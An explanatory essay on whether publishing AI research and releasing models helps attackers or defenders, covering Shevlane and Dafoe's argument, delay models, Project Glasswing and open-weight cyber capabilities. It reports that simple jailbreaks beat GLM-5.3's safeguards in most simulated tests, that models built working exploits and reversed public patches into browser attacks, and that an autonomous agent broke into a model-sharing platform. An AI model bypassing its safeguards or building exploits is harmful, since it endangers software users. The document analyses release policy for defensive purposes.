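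A detector that does well in a balanced test can also do badly where fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles on a platform are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 92 percent of each kind. It will catch 92 of the fakes but also flag 792 of the 9,900 real articles, so about nine in ten of its alarms will be false. This was one reason Zellers and colleagues wanted humans to stay involved. Zellers (2019) warned on the project's website, *Grover*, that the detector was "not a panacea" and that its performance might degrade in practice.

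Detection is even harder to deploy on telephone calls. To catch the imitation of the chief executive, somebody would have to monitor calls and pay for a lot of computing, and the system would sometimes interrupt ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps only as much as the detectors that people can deploy. The Grover figures date from 2019, and generators have since become far more capable, so the figures don't show the odds today. But an attacker could filter the output or train a larger model regardless of Grover's particular weaknesses.

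### Defenders who already know

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the main defenders will sometimes be large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may not need the publication. They point to Facebook, which expected to spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019. A company like that is more likely than most attackers to discover a result independently.

Some attackers, such as states that run disinformation campaigns, may be as capable as AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They add that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have had the original idea.

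The same reply applies to defenders, where the argument is weakest. Facebook's knowledge protects people on Facebook but does little for a local newspaper's comment section or a small bank unless Facebook shares it. Independent researchers who want to check a platform's claims about its own defenses also need access to the technology. Shevlane and Dafoe say only that large companies will be the defenders "in some cases", so the existence of small defenders does not refute their argument, but it does limit it to misuse that passes through large platforms.

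Many small defenders could not use a paper about text generation. A filter they can install would help them more, and researchers could release one without the generator if the two can be separated. They could not be separated in Grover's case, because the detector was an adapted version of the generator.

### How strong the conclusion is

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that the security value of publishing AI research will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and ask for further research on each of their main points. They don't estimate the fraction or measure how much harm publications have caused or prevented.

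Shevlane and Dafoe's fallback claim is that publication at least appears to do less for security in AI than in software. This claim is easier to defend because it requires only a difference between the two fields, so it could be true even if publishing AI research usually reduced misuse. But the evidence for it is mostly about defenders. Attackers may find an AI paper harder to use than a working exploit, which would offset some of the disadvantage of publishing in AI. This matters less when researchers release the trained model with the paper, as most of the teams in the GPT-2 dispute eventually did.

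"AI research" is also a broad category. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that poses as a human on a dating app may differ in how much they favor attackers or defenders. They therefore advise researchers to assess each strand of research, or family of related methods, separately, and to consider what later work it is likely to lead to. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

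This advice leaves researchers to decide how broadly to define a strand, and their choice can change the verdict. A paper on imitating a voice from a short recording looks dangerous as part of research on impersonation, but within speech synthesis in general it belongs with tools for people who have lost their voices, although the framework would count that benefit separately from security. It is probably more useful to ask what someone would have to change to stop the misuse. The rules for software may fit well if the problem is a flaw in a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can correct it for everyone at once. They fit badly when millions of people would have to stop trusting a familiar voice.

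## How the argument was used in later debates over releasing AI models

Later writers extended Shevlane and Dafoe's argument from research papers to whole models. It is much harder to show that the argument changed how any developer released a model.

### From publication to hosted models

Shevlane continued the work in his Oxford thesis, drawing on 42 interviews conducted with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. He studied the staged release of GPT-2, the online service through which OpenAI offered its successor GPT-3, and new ethics rules at AI conferences. In their 2020 paper, he and Dafoe had examined when publishing is harmful, and he now turned to how a field that was used to sharing everything could start to hold some things back.

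Under the normal rules of AI conferences, authors can demand credit for their ideas but can't stop anyone from using them. Researchers are also expected to share the software they built. Shevlane wrote that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific results even though anyone can put them to use.

Staged release was an attempt to change this, but Shevlane argues in his thesis that it depends on coordination between labs. OpenAI could delay the release of its own model, but not the release of the replica from Brown. Shevlane found a few minor successes in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall.

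In 2022, Shevlane argued for structured access, in which people use a model through a service the developer controls, without getting a copy of it. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and fix flaws centrally.

Hosting can also shut defenders out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial hosted models, but the services blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The staff instead used their own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted private model as a fallback.

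### A stronger claim about open weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied the offense-defense balance to models whose weights anyone can download. It focused mainly on future models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Shevlane commented on the paper, and several of its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he and Dafoe had written theirs.

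Seger and colleagues agree that openness helps defenders more than attackers in traditional software. They give four reasons to expect something different from increasingly capable AI models:

- Attackers can disable the safeguards and train the model to do new dangerous things.
- Open weights show attackers ways to exploit the model that they could not easily have discovered otherwise.
- Research on a model's safety flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often difficult.
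- Developers can't ensure that everyone with a copy installs an improved version.

The last three items on the list correspond to factors in the 2020 paper: what attackers would have known anyway, whether a solution exists, and how easily it spreads. The first is specific to releasing a model. The list doesn't include Shevlane and Dafoe's main argument, about social habits, so Seger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mostly by looking at flaws in the models.

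Seger and colleagues also state the argument more strongly than Shevlane and Dafoe, who tentatively wrote that publishing would be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases". Seger and colleagues predict that, for a whole class of models, the balance is "likely to skew more towards offense" as the models become more capable. "More" could mean only "more than in software", which would be close to Shevlane and Dafoe's fallback claim. But neither paper measured the balance, so the stronger wording doesn't reflect better evidence.

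They still thought open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They recommended that developers keep some future models closed, "at least initially", and consider staged release or structured access instead.

### Commey's model of delay

Commey turned two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into equations, citing them for both: whether attackers would get the capability anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

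Suppose a lab withholds a model. Attackers and defenders can still look for a substitute by building one, stealing one, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to a group, releasing it immediately adds this much to the capability the group can expect to have at time t:

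q · e^(−λt)

In Commey's example, q is 1 for both groups and t is one year. Adversaries have a λ of 0.2, so without release they would wait five years on average, and release adds 0.819 to their expected capability. Defenders have a λ of 1.5 and would wait eight months on average, so release adds 0.223 to theirs, and adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much as defenders.

If the rates are reversed, the defenders gain 0.819 and the adversaries 0.223. Supporters of open weights worry about this case. An intelligence agency may be able to steal a model or buy access to one, while a small security team goes without.

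The effect of a release also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. They therefore gain more from its release than defenders do, 0.677 compared with 0.607. In Commey's analysis, opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full value of a released model because they have almost no other way to get one, much like the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

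A lab can also give the model to selected defenders first and to everyone later. This produces a real head start only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

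The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window has only a 0.11 probability of success, and even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. With the rates Commey uses as a baseline, 2.5 per year for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, the same one-year window would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

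Commey notes that this has the same structure as coordinated disclosure, with selected defenders in the role of the vendor. But the defenders may have to protect thousands of products instead of repairing one.

All these rates are illustrative, and the best policy changes with them. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Permanent controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32.3 percent with a wider one. The comparison also includes benefits beyond security, such as privacy and competition.

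The model's assumption that the two groups search independently is particularly doubtful, because another company's open-weight release can give both groups what they are looking for at the same moment. One such release happened in August 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a defender-first release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company says the model is good at security because it is good at understanding and modifying complex software in general, so attackers and defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. Anthropic's two later updates on the project do not cite Shevlane and Dafoe, so Glasswing is useful as a test of their argument but not as evidence that they influenced the decision.

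The first users were about 50 organizations that build or maintain software underlying the internet and other essential infrastructure. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that other developers would soon have similar ones. Anthropic wanted the most important defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before then.

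In June the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were a tiny share of these, though they were chosen because so many others rely on their code.

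Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could use the model first. It then released them for anyone to download, less than five months after Glasswing began. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams rather than stay with a few closed-model companies.

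In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They acknowledged that the model could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had reason to stress the danger, but its figures show that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

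Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is mildly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's evidence on GPT-2. Victims of an intrusion often can't tell which model the intruder used, if any.

### The patching backlog

Shevlane and Dafoe's case for disclosure in software rests on the patch. Glasswing produced far more findings than anyone had patched, but the figures that people quote for and against the project count different things:

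| Result | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 271 fixed | Flaws in Firefox 150 that Mozilla found while testing Mythos Preview | Anthropic, May |
| More than 2,100 patched in three weeks | Flaws that companies patched with a publicly available Claude model, mostly in their own code | Anthropic, May |
| 75 of 530 patched | High-severity or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers | Anthropic, May |
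| 217 of 37,966 fixed | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger, whatever their severity | VulnCheck, November |

The last row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software vulnerabilities and has been openly skeptical of Glasswing from the start. Its count of 217 fixes can't include all of Mozilla's 271, so the ledger doesn't record everything the project achieved. The total of 37,966 findings is also a poor measure of what maintainers failed to do, since only 7,349 had been made public. The fixes come to 0.6 percent of all findings and 3 percent of the public ones.

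Even 217 may be too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, and Anthropic warned in May that it was probably missing patches released without public notice.

Some findings are also not worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 of the published reports. They judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's own reviewers had been more positive in May. They and outside firms had checked 1,752 findings the model rated as serious and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

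There is still a backlog. In May, according to Anthropic, most maintainers were within the usual 90 days for preparing a patch. But from September to November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes to its ledger. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so the main shortage was of people to check reports and write patches.

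Mozilla has paid staff, controls its own code and can send updates straight to its users. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who may have to check a stranger's report before they can begin a repair. Some defenders can therefore patch software much more easily than others, and this difference matters more now that AI has made flaws much easier to find. The contrast between software and AI is weaker than it looked in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can account for this, because it includes defenders' capacity to use what they learn, but they were too optimistic about software in general.

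Publishing a security fix also discloses the flaw, and attackers can now exploit that disclosure faster. Firefox users, for example, are exposed between the publication of a fix and its arrival on their computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the AI model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent Firefox releases. One attack, which used $1,000 worth of computing, could read a user's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the user loaded a web page.

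### How much time delay can buy

Withholding a model can keep its capabilities from ordinary attackers only until someone releases a comparable one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

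The estimated lag depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, but on simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it had only a few of these simulations, none of which included people defending the network. It also cautioned against using the lag to predict how soon open-weight models would match the recent jump to Mythos Preview.

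*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of building exploits, while the leading US models scored 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

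A month earlier, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep these capabilities from malicious users. The July results suggest that this claim was premature, but by Anthropic's account it was largely true by September.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index by the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months. Counting back from August, that would make GLM-5.3 equivalent to closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests put it much closer to Mythos Preview. The two-month disagreement matters because the whole head start lasted less than five months.

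A lag of four to seven months covers one or two of the 90-day periods vendors usually get to prepare a patch. That may be enough for a browser maker, but it is very little for industrial control systems, which RAND found rarely receive updates.

The lag also varies by attacker. A state agency may steal or build a substitute sooner, while an amateur may be unable to run a large model even after its release. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3. But some open-weight models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

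Closed developers cannot lengthen this period by themselves. OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-2. Z.ai's two-week delay added a little time. In October, Moonshot went further and said it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This could keep casual users from misusing the model, but a skilled group with the weights could try to train those abilities back in.
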